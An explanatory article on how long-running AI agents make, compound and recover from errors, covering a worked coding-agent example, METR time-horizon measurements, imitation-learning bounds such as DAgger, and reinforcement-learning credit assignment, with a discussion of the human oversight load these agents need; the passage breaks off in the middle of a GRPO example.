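# Learned recovery from mistakes and the oversight that long-running AI agents need

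## Agents, mistakes, recovery and oversight

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by acting, reading the result and acting again. A coding agent, for example, opens files, edits them, runs commands and reads the output. A step is one action and the observation that follows it. A long task can take hundreds of steps, so the agent will almost certainly make some mistakes. Agents can fix some of these mistakes without help, and training can make them better at it. How well they do this directly affects how much human supervision they need on long tasks.

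### One run, two errors

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to convert every timestamp in its billing software to UTC, the world's common reference time. At step 40, the agent renames a function but misses one line that still uses the old name. At step 42, it runs the tests, which are small programs that check that the software works correctly. One test crashes with an error message that includes the missing function's name. The agent corrects the line, runs the tests again and continues.

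At step 90, the agent writes the script that converts the old records, assuming they are all in New York time. Those from before 2021 are in London time because the company used a different server then. The test data contain only recent records, so every test passes. The script overwrites the old values, and the agent reports that the work is complete. Months later, an accountant finds a batch of old invoices dated a day late.

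The overlooked line and the time-zone assumption are both errors, meaning wrong actions or beliefs that leave the task in a worse state, whether or not the task later fails. A failure is a run that ends without achieving its goal or that leaves lasting damage. The overlooked line caused no failure, because the agent resolved it without outside help. This is called self-recovery, and an agent's self-recovery rate is the share of its errors that it resolves this way. The time-zone assumption was a silent error, one that produces no immediate sign that anything is wrong. It caused the run to fail, even though the run appeared to succeed.

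The research literature uses similar definitions. *When to Intervene?* (2026), an empirical study of errors and self-recovery in language-model agents, defines an error as an incorrect state of the system that may lead to failure, and treats the error's onset, its recognition and the recovery as separate events. Some errors disappear without any sign that the agent noticed them, as when it rewrites a faulty file for some other reason, so the researchers labelled recognition and recovery separately. For the same reason, a high self-recovery rate is weak evidence that an agent is good at spotting its own mistakes.

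An irreversible action is one whose effects the agent cannot undo with the means available to it. If the agent overwrote the old times without keeping a copy, that action was irreversible for the agent, even if the company's engineers could restore the data from a backup it couldn't access. Failure severity is how much harm a failure does, as distinct from how often failures occur. A run that ends in half-finished code that everyone ignores and a run that corrupts the accounts each count as one failure, but the second is more severe.

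### What training changes

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. In a language-model agent, the model is the policy. It takes the text of the task so far (instructions, earlier actions and their results) as input and gives each possible next action a probability, written $\pi(a \mid h)$ for action $a$ after history $h$. Whether the agent recovers from an error depends on what the policy does in the situations that follow. After the crash at step 42, the agent will get stuck if its policy puts most of the probability on running the same command again, but will probably recover if the policy favours opening the file named in the error message.

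The state is everything that affects what happens next, including the code, the database, the running servers and the agent's own notes. An agent observes only part of it. The London-time records were part of the state from the beginning, but they did not appear in anything the agent read. Errors change the state, and therefore the situations the policy faces later. This can lead to compounding error, in which one error makes later errors more likely or more harmful, so that the total harm grows faster than the number of steps.

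A reward is a number that scores a step or a whole run. For a coding task, it might be 1 if all the tests pass at the end and 0 if any fails. Such a reward measures only what the tests check. In the billing example, it would have favoured repairing the overlooked line, since the tests fail without that repair, but given nothing for discovering the London records.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure assigns rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy $\pi$ to make actions from high-scoring runs more probable. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Because the agent produces these practice runs itself, they contain its own errors, and runs in which it repairs a damaging error tend to score higher than runs in which it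 does not. Training can therefore teach recovery without anyone having to specify what a good repair looks like.

### The simplest model of accumulation

Suppose that a task takes 100 steps, that every step must succeed, and that each fails with a chance of 1%. The chance of finishing is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In general, with a failure chance of $\varepsilon$ per step and $n$ steps,

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

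With the same 1% chance of error per step, an agent has a 90% chance of finishing 10 steps and less than a 1% chance of finishing 500. For a 50% chance of finishing 1,000 steps, $\varepsilon$ would have to fall to about 0.07%. On this arithmetic, even a good agent seems to have little chance of finishing a long task.

The model makes two assumptions. The first is that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long runs, lists several ways in which errors build up. Only repeated exposure, in which more steps give more chances to slip, fits the formula. The formula does not cover contamination (a wrong result stays in a file or in the agent's notes, and later steps use it), drift (the agent departs from the goal or plan) or cascades (one error influences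 several later events).

Dependence between errors can also make an agent succeed more often than the formula predicts. An agent that makes no errors on half of its tasks and fails 2% of steps on the other half still has an average error rate of 1% per step. But it finishes about 57% of 100-step tasks, because its errors are concentrated in runs that would have failed anyway.

The other assumption is that no error can be repaired. The formula treats the overlooked line at step 40 as the end of the run, but the agent lost only a few steps to it. Once repair is possible, what matters is the rate of unrepaired errors. This may be far lower than the overall error rate, or hardly lower if most of an agent's errors resemble the one at step 90.

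### Time horizons

The most widely used measure of how long a task agents can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password; the longest take many hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the typical time of the successful attempts (the geometric mean) became the length of the task. For some of the longer ones the researchers had to estimate it. They then ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

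$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the length of the task in human time, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$ the probability is one half. That value $h$ is the model's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time.

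Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was about 15 minutes. Across models released from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every 212 days.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, although people often take it for the length of time that an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success is not 50% on every task of about that length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third and failed every time on another third. Under the independent-step model with a single error rate, tasks of similar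 length should have similar odds of success. These results suggest that much depends on whether a task contains something the AI model cannot do.

Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. As part of their evidence, they compared failed runs by two OpenAI models, the older GPT-4 and the newer o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 GPT-4 failures and 2 of 32 o1 failures. Failures from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it rose from 8 to 16.

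This evidence is suggestive but weak. The samples are small, o1's failures came on harder tasks, and METR ran o1 in slightly different agent software because o1 seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from its environment. The counts also cover only failed runs, so they omit errors that agents fixed in runs that succeeded. The models being compared also differ in much besides reinforcement learning.

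Time horizons have grown a great deal since. METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

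The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. METR's January 2026 update (METR, 2026) used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 models and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

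A larger reservation is that the horizon figures cover little work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and silent errors are a particular danger in such work. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply there than in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and the method has driven gains, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, than on cleaner tasks of the same length.

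### Four kinds of oversight work

Oversight load is the time people spend approving, watching, correcting and checking per hour of agent work. An agent that repairs more of its own errors affects the time spent on each of these activities differently.

In an approval system, a reviewer permits or refuses an action before the agent takes it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends human review for actions that are high-stakes or irreversible and for cases where the agent is unsure what the user wants, but warns that very frequent requests can make the reviews worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred, and argues that the busier guard can be less safe because the reviewer tires. This conclusion comes from modelling, not from an experiment on people. Approval also depends on what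 the reviewer knows. A request to run the conversion script at step 90 would have helped only if the reviewer had remembered the London server.

The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched agents' runs as they happened, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning without being prompted. The researchers suspect this was because the developers delegated small tasks that finished quickly. That reason applies less as runs grow longer.

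Correcting an agent means stopping it, redirecting it or repairing its work. This happens at intervention points, moments in a run when a person or another system checks or redirects the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. Self-recovery reduces this part of the oversight load most directly, as with the overlooked line at step 40, which took up no one's time.

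Checking means reviewing the finished result. Users do this by hand and find it tedious, according to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), which also describes automated tests as a poor stand-in for correctness in everyday use. For example, METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that on 18 real software tasks, agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that the projects could not use as it was. Even if an agent repaired every error its tests exposed, the person checking the billing job would still have as much to read as before, and fewer visible faults to prompt a closer look.

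Whether learned recovery reduces the oversight an agent needs depends on how often the agent still needs help after repairing what it can, when that help must come, and how bad the remaining failures are. A person who steps in too early does work the agent would have done, and one who steps in after an irreversible action may be too late. An agent that fails a tenth as often causes the same total harm if each failure does ten times the damage.

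## Why an imitating agent's errors compound

The formula $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ treats an agent's mistakes as independent. They often are not when the agent learned its task by copying an expert, because one mistake can put the agent in a situation the expert never showed it how to handle. Researchers who study robots and game-playing programs were working on this problem long before language-model agents existed. Their theory gives conditions under which errors do or do not compound.

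In imitation learning, a policy learns from records of an expert at work. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the action the expert took in each recorded state. Language models start out similarly, by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning.

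### A car that leaves the road

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, uses a racing video game to explain the problem. A person drives some laps while a program records each screen image and the steering angle the person chose. A simple linear model then learns to predict the angle from the image, and it does this well even for images not in its training data. But when the model drives, the car comes off the track three or four times a lap, and more data of the same kind does not fix this.

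Sooner or later, the model steers a little differently from the person. The car drifts away from the middle of the road, and the next image shows a view that was rare when the person was driving. The model's prediction for this image is more likely to be wrong, which can take the car closer to the edge, where there is even less training data. A program that labels photographs does not have this problem, because a wrong label on one photograph does not affect the next one.

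### From a small error rate to a large cost

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes how bad this compounding can get in a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the racing game, a step might cost 1 if the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run under policy $\pi$, $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, and $\hat\pi$ is the clone's. The analysis counts any action that differs from the expert's as an error, whether or not it does harm.

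Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance that the clone errs at step $t$ if the expert has been in control until then, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these chances over all $T$ steps. $\varepsilon$ is the error rate a developer would measure by testing the clone on fresh demonstrations. The argument assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and it has three steps.

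1. Until its first error, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a state that the expert could have reached. The chance that its first error comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$.
2. The chance of at least one error during the run is at most the sum of these chances, $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T = T\varepsilon$.
3. After the first error, the clone may be in states that the expert never visits, and $\varepsilon$ gives no information about how it behaves there. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most $T$.

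Multiplying the chance of an error by the most it can cost gives

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon \cdot T = J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of steps a single error can spoil.

With a 1% error rate and a 100-step task, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100. A 100-step run can't lose more than that, so the bound guarantees nothing. Some policies do lose that much. For example, a clone that always errs at step 1 but agrees with the expert in every later state the expert visits has an average error rate of exactly 1%. If the first error makes every later step fail too, the clone loses all 100 steps.

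A steadier risk does less damage, but the damage still grows faster than the task. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write out the expected cost when the chance of error is the same at every step and the first error ruins the rest of the run:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this comes to about 0.5 for a 10-step task and about 37 for a 100-step task. Making the task ten times as long therefore raises the cost about seventyfold.

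Even errors that aren't fatal can compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. An error inverts all later outputs until another error inverts them back. With a 1% error rate when the previous output is correct, their formula gives about 29 wrong outputs in a sequence of 100, compared with one if the errors were independent.

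Bagnell points out that $T$ can be how long the effects of one mistake can last, rather than the full length of the task. Suppose a 500-step job consists of 25 pieces of 20 steps each, and a mistake in one piece cannot affect another. At a 1% error rate, the bound for each piece is $20^2 \times 0.01 = 4$, so the bound for the whole job is 100. If a mistake could affect everything after it, the bound would be 2,500, five times the largest possible loss for the job.

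### DAgger

The obvious remedy is to show the learner what to do after a mistake. Ordinary demonstrations rarely do this, because a good expert makes few mistakes. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects training data from the learner's own runs:

1. The expert performs the task, and a policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
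2. The policy performs the task itself, errors included, while the program records every state it reaches.
3. For each of these states, the expert gives the action it would have taken. The program stores this answer but does not carry it out.
4. The new pairs of states and actions join all the earlier ones, and a new policy learns from the combined data.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds. The developer keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

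The expert can also take some of the actions in the first few rounds, so that a poor early policy does not fill the data with states a better policy would never reach. Bagnell reports that in the racing game, DAgger soon cut falls per lap to nearly zero, using the same number of expert examples as the clone that fell three or four times.

DAgger is on-policy, which means it trains the learner on states that the learner itself reaches, including those its errors lead to. Reinforcement learning is also usually on-policy, but it uses rewards instead of an expert's answers.

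### Why the cost can grow in proportion to length

The bound for DAgger depends on the recoverability parameter $\mu$, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ to the end of the run if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert makes every later choice. Then

$$\mu = \max_{s,a,t}\big[\,Q_t(s,a) - Q_t(s,\pi^*(s))\,\big].$$

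If the expert can undo any wrong action within a couple of steps, $\mu$ is about 2, however long the task is.

To derive the bound, imagine a series of runs in which the learner acts for the first $k$ steps and the expert finishes the task. Write $J_k$ for the expected cost of such a run. $J_0$ is the cost when the expert does everything, and $J_T$ is the cost when the learner does. The gap between them is the sum of the small changes from one run to the next:

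$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{k=1}^{T}\,(J_k - J_{k-1}).$$

The runs behind $J_k$ and $J_{k-1}$ differ only in who chooses the action at step $k$. The learner has made all the earlier choices in both, and the expert makes all the later ones. If the learner chooses the same action as the expert, the cost is the same. If it chooses a different one, the extra cost is at most $\mu$. With $\varepsilon$ as the learner's average error rate in the states it reaches itself, the total is

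$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu T \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $T = 100$ and $\mu = 2$, this bound is 2, compared with 100 for cloning. For a task of 1,000 steps, the bounds are 20 and 10,000, and the cloning bound is then ten times the largest total loss possible in a run of that length.

In the bound for cloning, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the expert's states, while in the bound for DAgger it is the error rate in the learner's own states. The second rate may well be higher, since the learner faces a wider range of situations. The full guarantee for DAgger uses the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected in training, adds a constant, and requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with $\mu T$. If no available policy can copy the expert well across all those states, DAgger does not guarantee a low cost.

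### The expert's ability to recover, and the learner's

The parameter $\mu$ describes how well the expert, not the learner, could recover from the learner's error. Researchers sometimes confuse the two. For example, *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents small $\mu$ as an assumption that the learner can recover from its own mistakes, but the definition of $\mu$ does not depend on the learner's policy.

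The learner's ability to recover affects the bound through $\varepsilon$. A clone might err on 1% of steps while it is on course but, after its first error, err on every later step. Over 100 steps, its average error rate in the states it visits is $\varepsilon \approx 0.37$. With $\mu = 2$, the bound is $2 \times 100 \times 0.37 = 74$. The bound is this high because the clone never learned to correct its errors, even though an expert could have corrected each one in a step or two.

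In the billing example, an engineer who took over just after the agent missed a line could have fixed it in a few steps, but could have done little about the old timestamps once the agent had overwritten them without keeping a copy. Because $\mu$ is a maximum, one irreversible action that the agent might take is enough to make it large. Keeping a backup that the expert can restore reduces $\mu$ without changing the agent. Liu and colleagues note that a small $\mu$ is often unrealistic where mistakes are dangerous.

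*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) analyzes three small problems that differ in how hard it is to recover. In each, one state carries no penalty and every other state carries a penalty of 1 per step. If one correct action leads back to the penalty-free state, cloning can still incur a total penalty on the order of $T^2\varepsilon$, because the clone may not have learned that action. If returning takes $k$ steps, DAgger's total penalty is on the order of $kT\varepsilon$. If returning is impossible, every method can incur a total penalty on the order of $T^2\varepsilon$.

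The only protection against unrecoverable errors is to make them less often as tasks get longer. According to *Of Moments and Matching* (2021), when $\mu$ is of order $T$, the error rate must fall in proportion to $1/T$ to keep the total cost proportional to $T$. If a task is ten times as long, the learner's error rate at each step has to be a tenth as high, even if the expert has labelled the learner's own states.

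### When asking the expert does not help

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound is stated in terms of the clone's error rate and doesn't show whether more demonstrations or a better method would lower that rate. Rajaraman and colleagues observed that cloning performs perfectly after a single demonstration on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound was tight. Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any method can do with limited data.

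The setting has a finite number of states, $S$, and what the learner finds out about one state tells it nothing about another. The right action in a state can also change from step to step. With $N$ demonstrations, for every method there is some problem on which its expected cost exceeds the expert's by at least the order of $ST^2/N$. When the expert is deterministic, cloning's worst-case excess is also of this order, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. To keep this excess the same when a task doubles in length, the learner needs four times as many demonstrations. The same limit applies to a learner that performs the task $N$ times and asks the expert what to do in the states it visits, as DAgger does.

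Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, explain why. At each step, the learner has about an $S/N$ chance of making a mistake because it has never seen what the expert does in that state. In the worst-case problem, it cannot recover from one. The chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is about $St/N$, and summing this over all $T$ steps gives roughly $ST^2/N$. DAgger's better bound still holds, because $\mu$ is of order $T$ in these worst cases.

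A learner that knows in advance how its actions will change the state can do better by planning a route back to familiar states, even if the expert never demonstrated one. The 2021 paper proves that the cost then grows as $T^{3/2}$, and that in general no method can improve on this rate.

In one version of DAgger, the expert labels a whole run at a time. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that this version needs no more data than behavior cloning, even if the agent can't recover from its errors.

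These worst cases describe language agents poorly, because language agents carry over what they learn from one situation to another. An agent that has learned to fix a missing import in one program can usually do so in another. It also has some idea of what common commands will do, so it falls between knowing nothing about the effects of its actions and knowing everything. The limit applies more to situations that are new in every important respect, such as an error in a company's private software whose behaviour no public text describes.

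### When plain cloning is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which cloning avoids the extra penalty for long tasks. They studied cloning with log loss, the standard loss for training language models. For each expert action $a$ in state $s$, the policy pays a penalty of

$$\log\frac{1}{\hat\pi(a \mid s)},$$

which is large when the policy gave a low probability to what the expert did.

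Foster and colleagues measure performance in rewards, so here $J$ is the expected total reward and the expert's is usually the higher one. Let $R$ be the largest total reward a run can earn, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of different policies that the learner could choose from. If the expert is deterministic then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

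The task's length does not appear in this formula. If a run earns a single reward of 1 for success, $R$ is 1, and a long task needs no more demonstrations than a short one, provided $|\Pi|$ stays the same. If every step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, as DAgger's does when $\mu$ is small.

The proof works with $\rho$, the chance that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a whole run. This chance is the same whichever of them is in control, because they act identically until the first disagreement. A run loses at most $R$ if they disagree and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is at most $R\rho$. The 2010 argument showed only that $\rho$ is at most $T\varepsilon$, which introduces an extra factor of $T$. Foster and colleagues showed that log loss controls $\rho$ directly. With $n$ demonstrations, $\rho$ falls in proportion to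 $1/n$, however long the runs are.

The result holds only if the same parameters choose the action at every step, as in a language model. If each step has its own parameters, a longer task requires learning more, and the bound again includes a factor of $T$. DAgger can then help by replacing $R$ with $\mu$ in the bound. Foster and colleagues proved that, with shared parameters, no method of asking the expert can beat cloning on every class of policies, even if $\mu$ is only 1.

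Experts whose choices vary are harder to copy. The loss then generally falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so halving the loss takes four times as many. If every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length, unless each action has only a limited effect on the final outcome.

The other main condition is realizability, which means that one of the policies available to the learner matches the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues met this condition in their experiments by training a neural network to copy an expert network of the same design. They scaled the rewards so that longer runs did not earn more. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game *Beamrider*, longer runs did not noticeably increase the copy's loss. The loss did grow with length in a language task where the model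 had to close a series of brackets in the right order. The researchers attributed this growth to longer sequences needing a more complex expert.

Language agents meet several of these conditions. They choose from a finite set of tokens, use the same parameters throughout, are often trained with log loss, and in many tasks earn a single reward for success. Realizability is more doubtful. An engineer demonstrating the billing conversion might remember the London server and handle the old records differently without writing down why. A model that learns from the transcript could copy the commands but would have no way to tell when they were needed. For a network with billions of parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ is enormous, so the formula is more useful for showing how the loss changes with length than for estimating its size.

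If no available model matches the expert, error can again grow with sequence length. Rohatgi and Block compared a trained model's error with that of the best model available to the learner. They proved that with ordinary next-token prediction, the ratio of these errors can grow with sequence length. A more robust version keeps this growth roughly proportional to length, and no next-token objective can do better. Other methods could in principle keep the ratio constant, but they face trade-offs between data and computation.

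Recovery can also help for reasons unrelated to task length. Foster and colleagues built a two-step problem in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a wrong first action is easy to correct. Cloning has to learn the whole pattern, which takes a great deal of data. DAgger can leave the first action partly wrong, learn the correction, and match the expert's performance after a few runs. The researchers call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows that learning to repair an error can be much easier than learning to avoid it.

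### Continuous actions

Robots often choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles or forces. A clone can reproduce a token exactly, but it will almost always get a steering angle slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these deviations can grow exponentially with the length of the task. A deviation that grows by 10% per step, for example, is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

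An imitating agent's errors can compound even in a stable system, where disturbances die away quickly on their own. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using its demonstrations. Each has an expert that controls it safely but would make the other system unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would not copy either expert. A learner that imitates the demonstrations closely will make one of the systems unstable, and small errors then grow exponentially. In a simulation of such a system, steering at random or not at all produced larger errors at first, but smaller errors by the end, than every learned policy the researchers tried.

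The result for stable systems assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions, and that its policy is simple, meaning that the action changes smoothly with the current state and any randomness is the same in every state. More complex policies can avoid the problem in this example. Cloning can also work well if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states around the expert's usual path. In unstable systems, errors grow exponentially on some tasks for every method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations.

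Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common robotics practices, action chunking and exploratory data collection, avoid compounding errors under different conditions. Both results assume that the expert can steer the system back after a small disturbance.

In action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. This keeps errors from compounding if the system is stable on its own and the chunks are long enough, because deviations then have time to die away before the policy's reactions can amplify them.

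For systems that are not stable on their own, the remedy is to add small random disturbances to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, so that the data include how the expert responds when slightly off course. Unlike DAgger, this does not require the expert to repeatedly label the learner's runs. On a simulated humanoid robot, the noisy demonstrations reliably improved performance, while DAgger sometimes did worse because the learner's runs were so poor.

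A coding agent chooses from a finite set of tokens, so the exponential result does not apply to it directly, but the idea behind the remedies may still be useful. Zhang and colleagues describe stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability, and in both settings the learner benefits from seeing how an expert gets back on course.

### Does compounding error explain why robots act in long bursts?

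Many robot policies carry out 10 or more actions before using a new camera image, although this makes them slower to react. Researchers often say this helps because it protects against compounding error. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation against another, which is that human demonstrators act on things they remember, while most robot policies take in only the last one or two camera images. For instance, when a policy copies a pause, two images don't show how long it has already waited.

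The researchers trained policies on four simulated tasks, including attaching a leg to a table. When the demonstrations came from people, the policies did best when they took several actions in a burst before observing again. When the demonstrations came from a program that used only information the policy also had, the policies did best when they observed after every action or almost every action. The researchers then changed the program in the table task by adding plans hidden from the policy and pauses of varying length, and longer bursts became useful again.

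The researchers also tried to reduce compounding error directly in the table task by adding training data. If compounding error were the main reason for using long bursts, more data should have made short ones work better. This was partly true with very little data. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the simple program did best with bursts of four actions. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, extra data made only a small difference.

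The researchers also used a variant of DAgger in which a person picks the moment in a failed run where a correction should begin. Three rounds of 40 corrections fixed many basic failures, such as missed insertions, but hardly changed the best burst length. Policies that learned from the program with hidden plans still got stuck in loops, lining up the table leg again and again without inserting it.

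With 16 or 20 past images instead of two, the policies trained on human demonstrations of the table task did best when they looked again after every one or two actions. On a real robot, the best policy with two images tipped a single pill out of a bottle in 75% of attempts, and the best with eight did so in 90%. Each setting had only 20 attempts, so that difference could be due to chance.

The study does not rule out compounding error as a cause. The researchers tested the remedies for it on only one task. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that longer bursts helped on a different task, even when the expert relied on no hidden information. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this earlier experiment may have used too little data, or that its expert, which succeeded only about 70% of the time, may have affected the result.

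Bagnell describes a drone, trained with DAgger to fly through a forest, that would dodge a tree, lose sight of it and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. More practice at correcting errors would not have solved this, because the drone could not remember where the first tree was. A language agent can usually read the record of its earlier steps, so it is less likely to have this problem until the record no longer fits in the model's context window and the agent's software starts to cut or summarize it.

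## How reinforcement learning trains recovery

DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action in every state the learner reaches. No team of engineers could do this for a coding agent that makes millions of practice runs. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for each run.

In the billing job, the agent passes the tests more often when it responds to the crash by opening the file named in the error message than when it just reruns the tests. The algorithm therefore makes the agent more likely to open the named file after similar crashes.

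*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers train models after the initial next-token stage, distinguishes between how often a model reaches a state and how likely it is to take useful actions once there. Recovery depends on how likely the agent is to take useful actions in states it would ideally never reach.

### What on-policy training fixes, and what it leaves

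The sum of small changes behind DAgger's bound is one case of a general identity, the performance difference lemma, which compares any two policies. Let $V_t^{\pi}(h)$ be the expected reward from step $t$ onwards, after history $h$, if policy $\pi$ makes every choice. Let $Q_t^{\pi}(h,a)$ be the same quantity if the next action is $a$ and $\pi$ makes every later choice. The advantage of the action is the difference between them, $A_t^{\pi}(h,a) = Q_t^{\pi}(h,a) - V_t^{\pi}(h)$. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

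$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(h_t,\,a_t)\sim\pi'}\big[A_t^{\pi}(h_t,a_t)\big].$$

The new policy's gain is therefore the sum of the advantages of its actions, averaged over the histories that the new policy produces. Cloning trains on the expert's histories instead, so its measured error rate can be misleading. Reinforcement learning samples histories from the current policy, changes the policy a little and samples again, so the training histories stay close to those the agent will produce next. This fixes the mismatch between training and use if the practice tasks resemble the real ones.

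The lemma also weighs errors differently from DAgger's bound. The recoverability parameter $\mu$ measures how much a wrong action hurts the outcome if the expert takes over afterward, whereas the advantage $A^{\pi}$ reflects what happens if the agent continues alone. If an engineer could fix an error in two steps but the agent can't fix it at all, the error may ruin the agent's whole run, and training will discourage it accordingly.

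Two problems remain. First, the right-hand side is still a sum over $T$ steps, so if the chance of an unrepaired error is the same at every step, a longer task still has more unrepaired errors. Second, the algorithm estimates advantages from sampled runs, so it cannot credit a repair that the agent never tries.

Suppose an agent makes the right repair after a certain error with probability $p$, and the run succeeds only with that repair. The repair then has an advantage of $1-p$. In the simplest methods, the average push towards it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, because the agent has to try the repair before the algorithm can reward it. This product is 0.09 when $p$ is 10%, but about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.1%. If eight runs reach the error, the chance that none of them contains the repair is 43% in the first case and over 99% in the second. An agent that never repairs the error in training gets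 no practice at the repair, but it can still learn to avoid the error, because other runs may succeed without making it.

### Credit for a run that contains its own repair

Many algorithms score a run as a whole. One common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SOD*, describe as part of their work on training small agents. The algorithm samples a group of runs of the same task and compares each run's reward $r_i$ with the others:

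$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

(A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Every action in run $i$ gets the same credit, $\hat A_i$. The algorithm makes actions with positive credit more likely and actions with negative credit less likely.

Take four runs of the billing job, with a reward of 1 if the tests pass:

- Run A renames the function everywhere. Reward 1.
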